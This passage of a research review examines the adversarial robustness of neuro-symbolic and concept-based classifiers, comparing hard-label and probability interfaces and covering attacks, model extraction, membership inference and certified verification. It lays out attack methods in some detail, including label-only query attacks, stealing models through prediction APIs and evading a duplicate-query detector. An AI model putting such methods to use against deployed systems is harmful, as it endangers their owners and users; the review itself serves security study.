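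The researchers also measured calibration by sorting predictions into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. For sums of two digits, it was 0.012 for every system. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.127 for the ordinary network and 0.161 to 0.177 for Scallop. For speech, it was 0.047 for the ordinary network, compared with 0.084 for Scallop at k = 3 and 0.053 at k = 20.

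Scallop's maximum error was usually higher, which Richards and colleagues attribute partly to scores that don't add up to 1. Discarding proofs has this effect. In the earlier example of two uncertain digits, the scores at k = 1 add up to 0.78. A designer who wants the system to refuse doubtful answers can't treat such scores as ordinary probabilities.

### Keeping only the best proof

Richards and colleagues suspected that improbable proofs would amplify the effect of each step of an attack. To test this, they took systems trained with a larger k and reduced k to 1 at test time. Their digit-task results seem to be for three images, judging by the accuracies.

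| Task | k in training | Success at that k | Success at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of digits | 3 | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| Sum of digits | 5 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| Counting 3s and 4s | 3 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Counting 3s and 4s | 5 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.959 | 0.958 |
| Leaves | 3 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Leaves | 5 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Leaves | 10 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
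| Speech | 15 | 0.849 | 0.851 |
| Speech | 20 | 0.834 | 0.834 |

In seven of the eleven systems, the success rate changed by 0.1 percentage points or less, and the largest change was 0.4 points, so the suspected effect was tiny or absent.

However, some of these tasks could hardly have shown an effect of k. The CIFAR-10 program gives each class exactly one pattern of concepts (a cat is an animal and a mammal with retractable claws). Reducing k to 1 removes nothing when a class has only one proof, so k can't explain why success on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.943 to 0.973 between systems trained with different values of k. That three-point spread probably reflects chance in training and attack, and is many times larger than any change in the table above. The leaf results were identical on every measure, which suggests that reducing k removed nothing there either.

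Digit sums are a better test, since a sum of 13 from three digits has 75 proofs. But the networks were very accurate on these images and probably confident too, in which case the best proof had nearly all the probability. The experiment provides little evidence about images that the networks classify with low confidence.

Scallop still gives every possible sum a score at k = 1, so it is not working with hard labels. These scores change smoothly as the images change, so a white-box attacker can compute their gradients. Anyone who sees the scores can also tell that a wrong sum's score is rising before it becomes the highest.

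The final decisions can differ as well. Eleven yes-or-no concepts have 2,048 possible patterns, and only ten of them match a class in the CIFAR-10 program. Suppose the network gives "animal" a probability of 0.9, "mammal" 0.4, "amphibian" 0.3 and every other concept close to 0. The hard labels describe an animal with no other features, which matches no class, so a strict hard-label program returns no answer. Scallop at k = 1 would still rank "dog" above "frog" and return "dog".

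For digit sums, however, Scallop at k = 1 makes the same decisions as a hard-label system, as in the earlier example. A hard-label version would therefore have had the same attack success rates, 0.062 and 0.065, on the same altered images. An attacker who knew the weights could have made those images by using the smooth program as a stand-in. This implies that switching to hard labels would have lowered the attack's success by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The researchers report no repeated runs for this test, so a difference that small could be chance, and another attack might have done better against either version.

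### A shortcut in Pathfinder

Pathfinder uses 32-by-32-pixel images of dots and dashed paths. For each image, the Scallop version's network outputs the probability that each of the 1,024 pixels contains a dot and that each of the 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels is connected. The program then looks for a chain of connections between two dots. Training uses only the correct yes-or-no answer for each image.

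Scallop's accuracy was 0.727 at k = 1 and 0.734 at k = 3, almost the same as the ordinary network's 0.726. But when Richards and colleagues plotted the concepts, they found that the concepts had little to do with the dots and paths in the images. Scallop's network had learned to produce the same arrangement of connections every time and to give its answer by switching a single dot on or off, so in effect it answered the question itself and the program only passed the answer along.

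This is a reasoning shortcut. The rules and training answers were consistent with several meanings for the concepts, and nothing in training favored the one the programmer intended. Marconato and colleagues give an example using their driving rule about red lights and pedestrians. A network can learn to report "red light" whenever it detects either one, and the car will still stop correctly every time. Suppose an engineer then reuses the network with a new rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency, the car will drive on even when a pedestrian is ahead, because the network reports the pedestrian as a red light.

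Accuracy on the original task can't reveal this mistake. A mathematical proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not help either if the network's "pedestrian" label corresponded to something else. According to Marconato and colleagues, whether a shortcut can arise depends on the rules, the training examples, the functions the network can learn and the training objective. Switching to another neuro-symbolic architecture is not enough to rule shortcuts out.

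On Pathfinder, the attack removed 71% of the ordinary network's accuracy, but 97% of Scallop's at k = 1 and 99% at k = 3. That left Scallop with about 2% accuracy or less on a yes-or-no question, where guessing would give about 50%. The attacker could therefore choose the answer for almost every image Scallop had originally got right.

Richards and colleagues link this vulnerability to the shortcut, which is plausible because an attacker only has to switch one dot instead of altering a convincing path. But they had no Scallop system that read the paths correctly for comparison. Such a system might be fragile too, since breaking a single connection can cut a path. Scallop was also more vulnerable than the ordinary network on leaves and speech, where they report no shortcut.

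Using hard labels at deployment would not remove a shortcut like this one. If a single dot encodes the answer, thresholding that dot gives much the same decisions as passing on its probability. Plotting the concepts exposed the problem here, and engineers can plot them with either interface.

### Attacks on concept bottleneck models

Researchers have also attacked concept bottleneck models, in which a learned classifier replaces the program. All the classifiers in the experiments described here received soft concepts.

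An attacker may want to change a system's explanation without changing its answer. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a knee X-ray. If an attacker raises the value of the concept "bone spurs" but the overall severity grade stays the same, a doctor may treat a problem that the patient doesn't have.

One study tested attacks on a model that used 112 concepts to classify bird photographs from the CUB dataset. One attack tried to lower the score of a concept that was present to below 0.5 without changing the predicted species. It succeeded for 66% of the targeted concepts when the concept detector and species classifier had been trained together, and for 56% when they had been trained one after the other. A standard attack that ignored the concepts removed only 1% of them. Training on altered images reduced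 the success rate to 23% at best.

Sinha and colleagues used the 0.5 threshold only to count successes, and the classifier still received the probabilities. This probably helped the attacker, because a concept that only just crosses the threshold would flip a hard label but barely changes a soft classifier's input, so the predicted species can easily stay the same. Hard labels might offer less protection when the reasoner uses fixed rules. In the driving example, if there is also a red light, an attacker can erase a pedestrian without changing the answer, whether the reasoner receives hard labels or probabilities.

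In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) instead measured whether the final answer stayed correct under attack. They compared concept models with an ordinary network that had the same layers but no training on concepts. On the bird photographs, the ordinary network was more accurate at L∞ budgets from 0.0005 to 0.001. Above that, the concept model whose parts were trained separately was more accurate, by 10.7 percentage points at 0.005. Even 0.005 is a weak attack compared with the 0.03 that Richards and colleagues used on photographs. When all the models were trained on attacked images, the ordinary network was about 9 points ahead.

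Rasheed and colleagues also argue mathematically that concepts make a model less sensitive to changes in the image. They write the answer's sensitivity as the product of two factors, the concepts' sensitivity to the image and the answer's sensitivity to the concepts, and argue that both are small because concepts filter out irrelevant detail. But the ordinary network has the same layers, so its sensitivity is a product of the same kind. The mathematics doesn't establish that the concept model's product is smaller, so that has to be tested by experiment.

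Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that such studies seem to conflict because they measure different things. Their experiment used a program that generates images from a numerical code and a list of concepts. They could alter an image continuously by making small changes to the code, or generate a new image by reversing concepts such as a bird's markings.

On generated birds, the concept model changed its answer more often than the ordinary network at every strength of random change. After correction for multiple tests, only the difference for reversing five of the 15 concepts was statistically significant. When the researchers searched for the most damaging change instead of choosing one at random, the concept model resisted changes to the code better but changes to the concepts worse. On a second dataset, which had ten easily distinguished classes, both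 models almost always kept their answers.

Zhang and colleagues found that the number of reversed concepts did not fully explain how often the concept model changed its answer. The total distance its concept scores moved was a better guide. This would be expected of a soft classifier, which can respond to score changes that reverse no label and ignore reversals of concepts it barely uses. However, they counted the reversals inside the image generator and measured the scores in the classifier, so the two measures don't compare hard and soft versions of the same output.

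A soft classifier's response to many small movements can be calculated directly if it is linear, meaning that it adds up the concept values with a fixed weight for each. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, uses this formula for the smallest change in the concept values that brings a wrong class level with the right one:

distance = margin / ‖w_wrong − w_right‖

Here w_wrong and w_right are the lists of weights for the two classes, and the double bars stand for the straight-line length of their difference. In a model with 312 concepts and 15 species of bird, the average distance was 0.46. Changing a single concept from 0 to 1 is a distance of 1. A distance of 0.46 spread evenly over all 312 concepts changes each by only 0.026. Hardly any label would change, so a hard-label classifier would receive almost the same input. The example of the five unlikely hazards shows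 the same effect on a smaller scale. However, the calculation assumes that the attacker can set the concept values freely, and no image may exist that produces the required combination.

Sridhar's defence adds a term to training that rewards larger distances, and the paper reports raising the average distance to more than 4,200. That figure can't be right for a working classifier. Concept values lie between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If changing the answer took a distance of 4,200, every possible image would receive the same answer, yet the reported accuracy at that setting is 61.6%. The abstract also gives the loss of accuracy as 2.2%, but the detailed results show a fall from 72.2% to 61.6%.

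Other attackers tamper with the concepts during training. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a backdoor triggered by a particular set of concept values instead of a patch of pixels. The survey also assesses ten types of concept model and rates only two as robust to small perturbations.

### The missing comparison

A brief search of the literature found no experiment that passes the reasoner hard labels instead of probabilities while keeping the network, rules and attack the same. Chen and Zhao did keep the network, circuit and attack fixed, but they changed how the reasoner combines probabilities, and both versions received probabilities as input.

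One of their tests uses five handwritten digits, and its dataset contains only certain combinations of them. Any two of these combinations that lead to different answers differ in all five digits. The original reasoner considers each combination separately. When an attack changes how the network reads one digit, probability moves to combinations that never occur in the data, and these may contribute little to the right answer. The modified reasoner groups each valid combination with every combination that differs from it in at most two digits, so the displaced probability still counts towards the right answer.

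When attacks targeted one digit at a time with an L∞ budget of 0.11, the original reasoner's accuracy fell below 40%, while the modified one's stayed above 80%. The modification made little difference on traffic signs, because an attack on one attribute, such as colour, also affected the network's predictions for the others.

Two soft reasoners differed by more than 40 points, so a fair test of the interface must also hold the reasoning method constant. Chen and Zhao's setting would suit such a test. A hard-label reasoner could take the five most probable digits and choose the answer with the nearest valid combination, which would correct up to two misread digits however confident the network was about them.

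A full experiment would deploy the same trained network and rules in three versions, one passing hard labels, one the best proof with its probability, and one full distributions. Researchers would design a white-box attack for each version, using a smooth substitute for argmax so that blocked gradients did not make hard labels look safer than they are. They would then run every altered image through all three versions to separate images that fool the network itself from those that exploit a particular interface.

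The choice of tasks would matter as much as the attacks. The designs give nearly the same results on sums of clearly written digits, so the experiment should also include long lists of unlikely hazards, votes with one doubtful member and constraints that the attack can break. It should count wrong answers and refusals separately. Researchers would need to train each network several times because of the three-point spread on CIFAR-10. They could also extend Corallo and colleagues' backdoor tests by poisoning a network once and deploying it with both interfaces.

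## What does an attacker gain from seeing probabilities instead of labels?

An attacker who has a system's weights can use its probabilities to calculate which pixels to change. An attacker without the weights can use the probabilities to tell whether an attack is making progress, to copy the network, or to learn about its training data. Researchers have measured these advantages mostly on ordinary classifiers, so we can only infer that they carry over to neuro-symbolic systems.

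### Gradients from the answer back to the image

In the driving example, the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. The derivative of the soft answer "stop" is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with respect to the red light and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 with respect to the pedestrian. A white-box attacker who wants the car to go therefore learns that a small cut in the red light's probability lowers the soft answer eight times as much as the same cut in the pedestrian's. The attacker can combine these derivatives with the network's own to find how every pixel affects the final answer, as the attacks on Scallop did.

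With hard labels, the threshold blocks this path, but the attacker can still take gradients from the network's raw scores. The rule shows which score to attack. The labels are "red light, no pedestrian", so changing the red-light label will change the answer.

Reading the rule gets harder as the number of concepts grows. The 21 yes-or-no concepts in Corallo and colleagues' driving task have about two million combinations. An attacker could use a solver to find the fewest labels to change, or follow the gradient of a soft version of the rules, as designers do in training. The soft version can change its answer at different inputs than the hard-label system does, so an attacker who uses the gradient has to test each altered image on the hard-label system.

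### Defences that only hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) measured how much protection blocked gradients give in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed without proof that they withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong, random or numerically useless. Standard attacks failed against these seven defences, although damaging inputs still existed within the budget. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while keeping to the limits the designers had set. Used alone, the six kept at most 9% accuracy under attack.

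Attackers can attack a step that has no useful derivative by running the real system forwards and using a smooth approximation of that step only when computing the gradient backwards. The straight-through method used in training is a special case. For an argmax interface, softmax is the obvious approximation. The approximation makes the gradients slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Using the approximation in both directions worked far worse against one defence and not at all against another, probably because the attack was then optimised against a different system from the real one.

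Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradients:

- an attack with one step does better than an attack with many
- an attack that uses no gradients does better than one that does
- random changes succeed where a gradient attack fails
- a larger budget does not increase the attack's success
- an unlimited budget does not bring success to 100%

*Square Attack* (2019) gives an example of the second sign. On a network for handwritten digits, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 69.2% after one run and to 36.0% after 100 runs from different starting points. An attack that saw only the network's scores reduced it to 2.4%.

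The last sign can mislead a tester of a neuro-symbolic system. In the backdoor experiments, the rules made the answer "forward and stop" impossible, so no image could produce it, whatever the budget. An attack aimed at that answer fails because of the rules, not a hidden gradient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the list does not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of the five signs may still hide its gradients.

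More recent work judges a defence by the best attack designed against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests defences for language models, assumes an attacker who knows the system's design and has ample computing power. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that tests using attacks not adapted to the defence often miss what a resourceful attacker could do. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence for classifiers and reports as its main result how the defence performs against the more successful of two attacks adapted to it. By this standard, if ordinary gradient descent fails against a hard-label system, that is almost no evidence that the system is robust.

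### What a single query reveals

An attacker without the weights has to learn from the system's responses. Suppose a classifier gives a red light a probability of 0.90. The attacker tries two small changes to the image, and the probability becomes 0.88 after one and 0.91 after the other. The attacker learns that the first change helps, because it made the classifier less confident in "red". If the classifier returned only labels, the attacker would see "red" all three times. *GSBA^K* (2025) presents an attack that uses probabilities to find which direction to change the image in, even while every nearby image still has the same label.

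Label-only attackers usually start on the other side of the decision boundary, where the network's label changes. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel et al., 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image the network already mislabels, however different it looks from the original image, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Many later attacks locate the boundary by testing the midpoint between a correctly labeled image and a mislabeled one, keeping the half that contains the change, and repeating. Ten queries narrow the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the starting distance.

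The Boundary Attack tries random steps and may need hundreds of thousands of them. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses fewer queries by estimating which direction to take. At a point on the boundary, about half of all small random changes produce the wrong label. The attacker averages the changes that do and subtracts the average of those that don't, which gives an estimate of the most direct way across. Labels alone are therefore enough to approximate a gradient. Argmax cannot block this attack because the attacker never differentiates anything. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point about the Boundary Attack.

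An attacker can also use labels to estimate a substitute for the missing probability. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack that adds random noise to an image many times and records the label of each noisy copy. If 70 out of 100 copies get the label the attacker wants, the attacker can use 0.7 as a score. This takes 100 queries and gives a standard error of about 0.05, whereas a system that displays its probabilities gives a more precise measure in one query. When the image is far from the decision boundary, all 100 copies get the same label and the attacker learns nothing.

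### How many queries does an attack need?

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest label-only attack in the comparison below. Successful L∞ attacks often use the full budget at every pixel, so the attacker only has to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value. The attack starts with a pattern based on the image's own mix of coarse and fine detail, then reverses the direction of change in blocks of pixels and keeps the reversals that bring the boundary closer.

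The figures are for attacks that try to make ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, give any wrong label to ImageNet photographs. The L∞ budget is 0.05. The attack success rate is the share of images for which the attack causes a wrong label within the query limit.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | label | 21% | 210 | 149 |
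| RayS | label | 100% | 522 | 263 |
| Liu and colleagues' attack | label | 100% | 180 | 39 |
| SignHunter | scores | 99.9% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack | scores | 100% | 73 | 11 |

The label-only figures come from Liu and colleagues, who used 200 images and a limit of 5,000 queries. The others come from *Square Attack*, which used 1,000 images and a limit of 10,000. Both sources average only over successful attacks, so HopSkipJump's mean covers only the easiest fifth of the images. The comparison is therefore approximate, but it suggests that seeing scores now cuts the mean number of queries by a factor of about 2.5 and the median by about 3.5. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes the gap as dozens of queries against thousands, which fits older label-only attacks better than the newest one. On four commercial image-labelling services, Liu and colleagues' attack typically needed 10 to 20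 queries.

The gap can be much wider if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on classifiers, report that the best label-only attack of this kind succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw the full probability vector almost always succeeded. These figures predate the newest label-only methods. A system that can only answer "stop" or "go" has just one wrong answer for each input, so the smaller gap, measured when any wrong label counts as success, is probably the better guide.

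Suya and colleagues also tested an intermediate case in which the attacker sees only the top class and its probability. Their attack for this case mostly did worse than a label-only attack. Seeing the probability cannot be a real disadvantage, because an attacker can always ignore it, so the result shows only that their attack used it poorly.

The extra queries a label-only attacker sends may not give the attacker away. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that such attacks send many highly similar images, often up to tens of thousands, which a service can look for in its records. But when Liu and colleagues added random noise to their queries, Blacklight, a detector that searches for near-duplicates, caught none of their attacks.

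### Copying the network

In a model extraction attack, someone submits inputs, records the outputs and builds a copy. The thief may want to avoid paying for the original, or may want a copy on which to develop white-box attacks. Probabilities make copying very easy for logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability. Take a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

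ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker wants the three unknown numbers w₁, w₂ and b. With both inputs at 0, the model returns 0.731, whose log-odds are 1, so b = 1. With inputs of 1 and 0, it returns 0.953, whose log-odds are 3, so w₁ = 2. With inputs of 0 and 1, it returns 0.119, whose log-odds are −2, so w₂ = −3. These three queries reveal the whole model, and d + 1 queries are enough for a model with d inputs.

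The same attacker would get only "yes", "yes" and "no" from labels, and countless other models would give the same answers. More queries would help the attacker locate the boundary, but never the scale of the weights, because doubling all three numbers leaves every label unchanged.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to copy models they had trained on Amazon's cloud service. They copied a classifier of handwritten digits in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tested. At the time, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML returned precise probabilities with their labels. Using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues could still make copies of several types of model that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times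 as many queries.

They also copied decision trees, which are closer to a symbolic reasoner. Each path through a tree ends in a confidence value that is often unique, so the value can identify the path. By changing one input at a time and watching when the value changes, the attacker can reconstruct the tests at the tree's branches. Copying two trees hosted by BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. The same approach might expose the rules of a neuro-symbolic system if users can see exact probabilities for its answers.

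An attacker usually copies a deep network by training a new network to imitate its responses. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) reviewed 44 papers on this method in *Attackers Can Do Better*. In every paper that compared labels with probabilities, probabilities produced better copies. Yet their own attacks used only labels, with at most 45,000 queries, and often matched or beat earlier attacks that assumed a stronger attacker. This may be partly because a copy imitates the original much better on images that the original classifies correctly. An accurate network's labels are mostly the right answers, so withholding its probabilities hides little of what it does.

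Most of these attacks need suitable images to submit. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, attacks that use artificial data instead usually take millions of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues cut that number about 100-fold by generating realistic images with a diffusion model.

Copying a deep network's exact function is harder, and until recently attackers needed the raw scores to do it. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first method that in theory needs only labels. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. Such methods apply to networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The decision boundary of such a network is made of flat pieces that meet at folds, where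 a unit switches on or off, and the positions of the folds contain information about the weights.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, then reduced the attack's running time to polynomial, so that it does not grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this for deep networks. A single unit that is almost always on can stop the attack, because it produces hardly any folds and observing one becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

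*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, and *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the step that determines the weights' signs. The experiments still use small networks, such as LeNet-5, or images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. They show that withholding scores does not make exact copying impossible, but they are far from copying a car's vision system.

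### Learning about the training data

A model inversion attack uses a model to reconstruct information about its training data. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used the confidence values of a face-recognition model to reconstruct a recognisable picture of a person in its training data. The attacker adjusts an image until the model's confidence in that person's name is as high as possible, which is much easier when each query returns a number. Tramèr and colleagues note that many inversion attacks work better with access to the weights, so an attacker who has copied the model can run them on the copy.

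Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so early attacks used the probabilities, and the obvious defence was to return only labels.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2020) shows that an attacker can infer whether an example was in the training data without seeing probabilities. An example on which the network is confident usually lies far from the decision boundary, and an attacker can measure that distance using only labels. This attack did at least as well as attacks that used the full probability vector. On data other than images, a variant that added random noise used 10,000 queries and came within 4 percentage points of the attacks that used probabilities. *OSLO* (2024) argues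 that label-only attacks typically need many queries and identify few members if the attacker must avoid false positives, and it proposes an attack that needs only one query. Returning only labels therefore makes membership inference more laborious but does not prevent it.

### What the reasoner receives and what the user sees

An attacker without the weights can exploit only what the system reveals, which may differ from what the reasoner receives. For example, a car can pass probabilities from its network to its reasoner but reveal only whether it brakes. A designer worried about copying or query attacks can therefore hide the probabilities without giving up soft reasoning.

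The same separation matters for defences that distort scores. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies a classifier's scores by a random factor, which leaves the top class unchanged but makes the displayed probabilities unreliable. In a neuro-symbolic system, the designer would have to distort only the copy that users see, because rescaling the scores can change a soft reasoner's answer.

An attacker who chooses both images can work out the network's output for the first digit from the sum. A sum of 9 could normally come from any of ten pairs of digits, but if the second image is a clear 0, the sum is the label of the first digit. If the system also displays a probability for each sum, those probabilities are almost exactly the network's probabilities for the first digit.

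A soft interface can reveal a probability even if users see only the final decision. Suppose a car brakes when the probability of at least one of two independent hazards exceeds 0.5. The network gives the first hazard a probability p, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker gradually raises the probability q of the second hazard, perhaps using a copy of the network to track it, and the car starts to brake at q = 0.4. At that point (1 − p) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, so p is about 0.17. If the network passed hard labels to the reasoner instead, the car would start to brake at q = 0.5 for any p below 0.5, and the attacker would learn only that the first hazard was labelled "absent".

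The interface also affects how many queries an attack needs, because it determines where the final decision changes. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, that images far from the decision boundary take more queries. So for a label-only attacker, the soft system would probably be easier to fool in the example of five unlikely hazards, and the hard-label system would probably be easier to fool in the example with two detectors out of three.

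Systems that display their concepts as explanations expose the interface between the network and the reasoner. The label of a ten-class classifier carries at most 3.3 bits per query. Eleven yes-or-no concept labels can carry up to 11 bits, and eleven probabilities can carry many more. With a probability for each concept, an attacker can track the displayed concepts separately, including those that don't affect the current answer. Oliynyk and colleagues' review includes four extraction attacks that use explanations together with labels or probabilities, although explanations in that literature are not necessarily lists of concepts.

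Showing concept labels instead of probabilities would reduce this exposure, but auditors who saw only the labels could not check the network's calibration or notice a classifier that relied on leaked information. A designer could show the probabilities to auditors and only the labels to ordinary users, provided that an attacker cannot pose as an auditor.

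## Can either design be proved robust?

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A certificate rules this out because it is a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a given size, the budget ε, changes the answer. Each certificate covers one image, so researchers usually report the share of test images they can certify.

### Certifying the labels one at a time

With hard labels, proving that the labels don't change can be enough to prove the whole system robust. In Bembenek and Murray's notation, the system's answer is p(g(f(x))), where g(f(x)) is the list of labels and p is the symbolic program. If the list is the same for every permitted change to the image, p receives the same input and returns the same answer.

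Engineers therefore only have to certify each label, and they can use existing tools for this. The *VNN-COMP 2025 Report* (Kaulen et al., 2025) gives an example task from a competition between such tools, consisting of a classifier of handwritten digits, one image, a value of ε and a time limit. Engineers can also certify a label with the margin rule described earlier if they know a Lipschitz constant for the network.

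Nobody has to analyse the program, so it can be a few lines of Datalog or a huge commercial solver, and engineers can change its rules later without repeating their work on the network. The concepts don't have to be independent either, because each label's certificate covers every permitted change to the image, including changes that target several labels at once. However, the program must be deterministic, because a solver that breaks ties at random or stops at a time limit could return different answers for the same labels.

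A certified label can still be wrong. In one of Bembenek and Murray's examples, a program reads two handwritten bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is a 1. If the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, the program still always returns the right answer, and engineers could certify all of the network's wrong labels.

### When one label has no certificate

If engineers can certify only 19 of 20 labels, this argument proves nothing about the answer, even if the last label hardly affects it. Suppose they have certified "red light" but not "no pedestrian". Under the driving rule, the car stops either way, but the engineers must examine the program to use that fact. One way is to run it with each possible value of the uncertified label and check that the answers agree. With m uncertified yes-or-no labels, this can take 2^m runs, or about a million when m is 20.

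A program that takes a vote may not need a certificate for every network's prediction. *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles* defines voting robustness as the smallest number of predictions that must change to alter the group's decision. If five networks all vote "red", an attacker has to change three votes to overturn the majority, so certificates for any three votes are enough, whatever happens to the other two.

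### Pushing intervals through the rules

Almost any change to an image changes the network's probabilities at least slightly, so engineers can't certify a soft output as constant. They have to prove that the final decision stays the same under every change the probabilities could undergo.

Manginas and colleagues attach the compiled circuit of rules to the end of the network and save the combination in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. Existing verification tools can then process the rules as if they were more layers of the network.

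Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and ε is 0.001, its interval runs from 0.499 to 0.501. To add two intervals, the verifier adds the two lower ends to get the new lower end and the two upper ends to get the new upper end. It multiplies intervals of probabilities in the same way. To subtract an interval from 1, it subtracts each end from 1 and swaps the results, so 0.2 to 0.4 becomes 0.6 to 0.8.

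Suppose the verifier has found that the probability of a red light stays between 0.4 and 0.6, and the probability of a pedestrian between 0.2 and 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) The rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" compiles to

p(stop) = p(red light) + (1 − p(red light)) × p(pedestrian)

The verifier works through it as follows:

- 1 − p(red light) is between 0.4 and 0.6
- multiplying by p(pedestrian) gives 0.08 to 0.24
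- adding p(red light) gives 0.48 to 0.84

The lower end is below 0.5, so the verifier can't certify "stop". But p(stop) can never really be 0.48. To get that value, the calculation used 0.4 for the red light in one place and 0.6 in another. The true range is 0.52 to 0.76, so the car stops in every case. (The total variation theorem would give an even wider range, 0.45 to 0.85.)

Interval bounds are sound because they always contain the true range, so any certificate based on them is valid. They are incomplete because they can fail to certify a robust decision.

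### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

If all the probabilities but one stay fixed, the circuit's output is a straight-line function of the remaining one. Its highest and lowest values therefore occur when every probability is at one end of its interval. Two concepts give four such corners:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
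| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.76 |

With n concepts there are 2^n corners, or about two million for the 21 concepts in Corallo and colleagues' driving task. Simple rules don't require checking every corner. Raising the probability of either hazard always makes "stop" more likely, so checking the first and last rows of the table is enough. If a concept in a rule sometimes favours an answer and sometimes counts against it, nobody can tell in advance which corner is worst.

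Manginas and colleagues prove that finding exact bounds is NP^#P-hard when the calculation starts from the original formula. The search over corners is the NP part, and the weighted model count at each corner is the #P part. Compiling the formula in advance does the hard part of the counting once, but the search must be repeated for each image. In the published version of their paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, they also show that a yes-or-no version of the core problem is NP^PP-complete, where PP is a yes-or-no counterpart of #P. This means it is among the hardest problems in NP^PP.

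### Certified digit sums

To test the method, Manginas and colleagues trained a network that reads single digits with 98% accuracy. They then grouped 10,000 test images into sums, using each image once, and compared two ways of finding the bounds. Both push intervals through the network. The relaxed method also pushes them through the circuit, while the other gives the network's intervals to an optimiser that finds the exact bounds for the circuit. These are the shares of sums they certified with an L∞ budget of 0.001:

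| Digits in the sum | Exact bounds for the circuit | Relaxed bounds | 0.952ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 90.63% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% | 86.28% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% | 82.14% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% | 78.20% |

The last column is a calculation made separately from the paper. It assumes that engineers could certify 95.2% of single digits, that the failures were spread randomly, and that a sum needed a certificate for every digit. Under those assumptions, they could certify 0.952ⁿ of the sums of n digits. The first row has to match because 95.2% is the square root of the two-digit result. The other rows test the idea, and they differ from the exact-bound results by only 0.1 percentage points for three and five digits and 0.8 for four.

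On this task, certifying the soft system seems to achieve about as much as certifying each digit's label. That makes sense because the network is usually confident and changing any one digit changes the sum. The same images may not pass both tests, though, and checking that would require certifying the digits individually.

Some of the sums are missing because the network misreads digits even without an attack. The paper counts only correct predictions as robust, so these misreadings probably account for about 2 of the 4.8 percentage points lost per digit.

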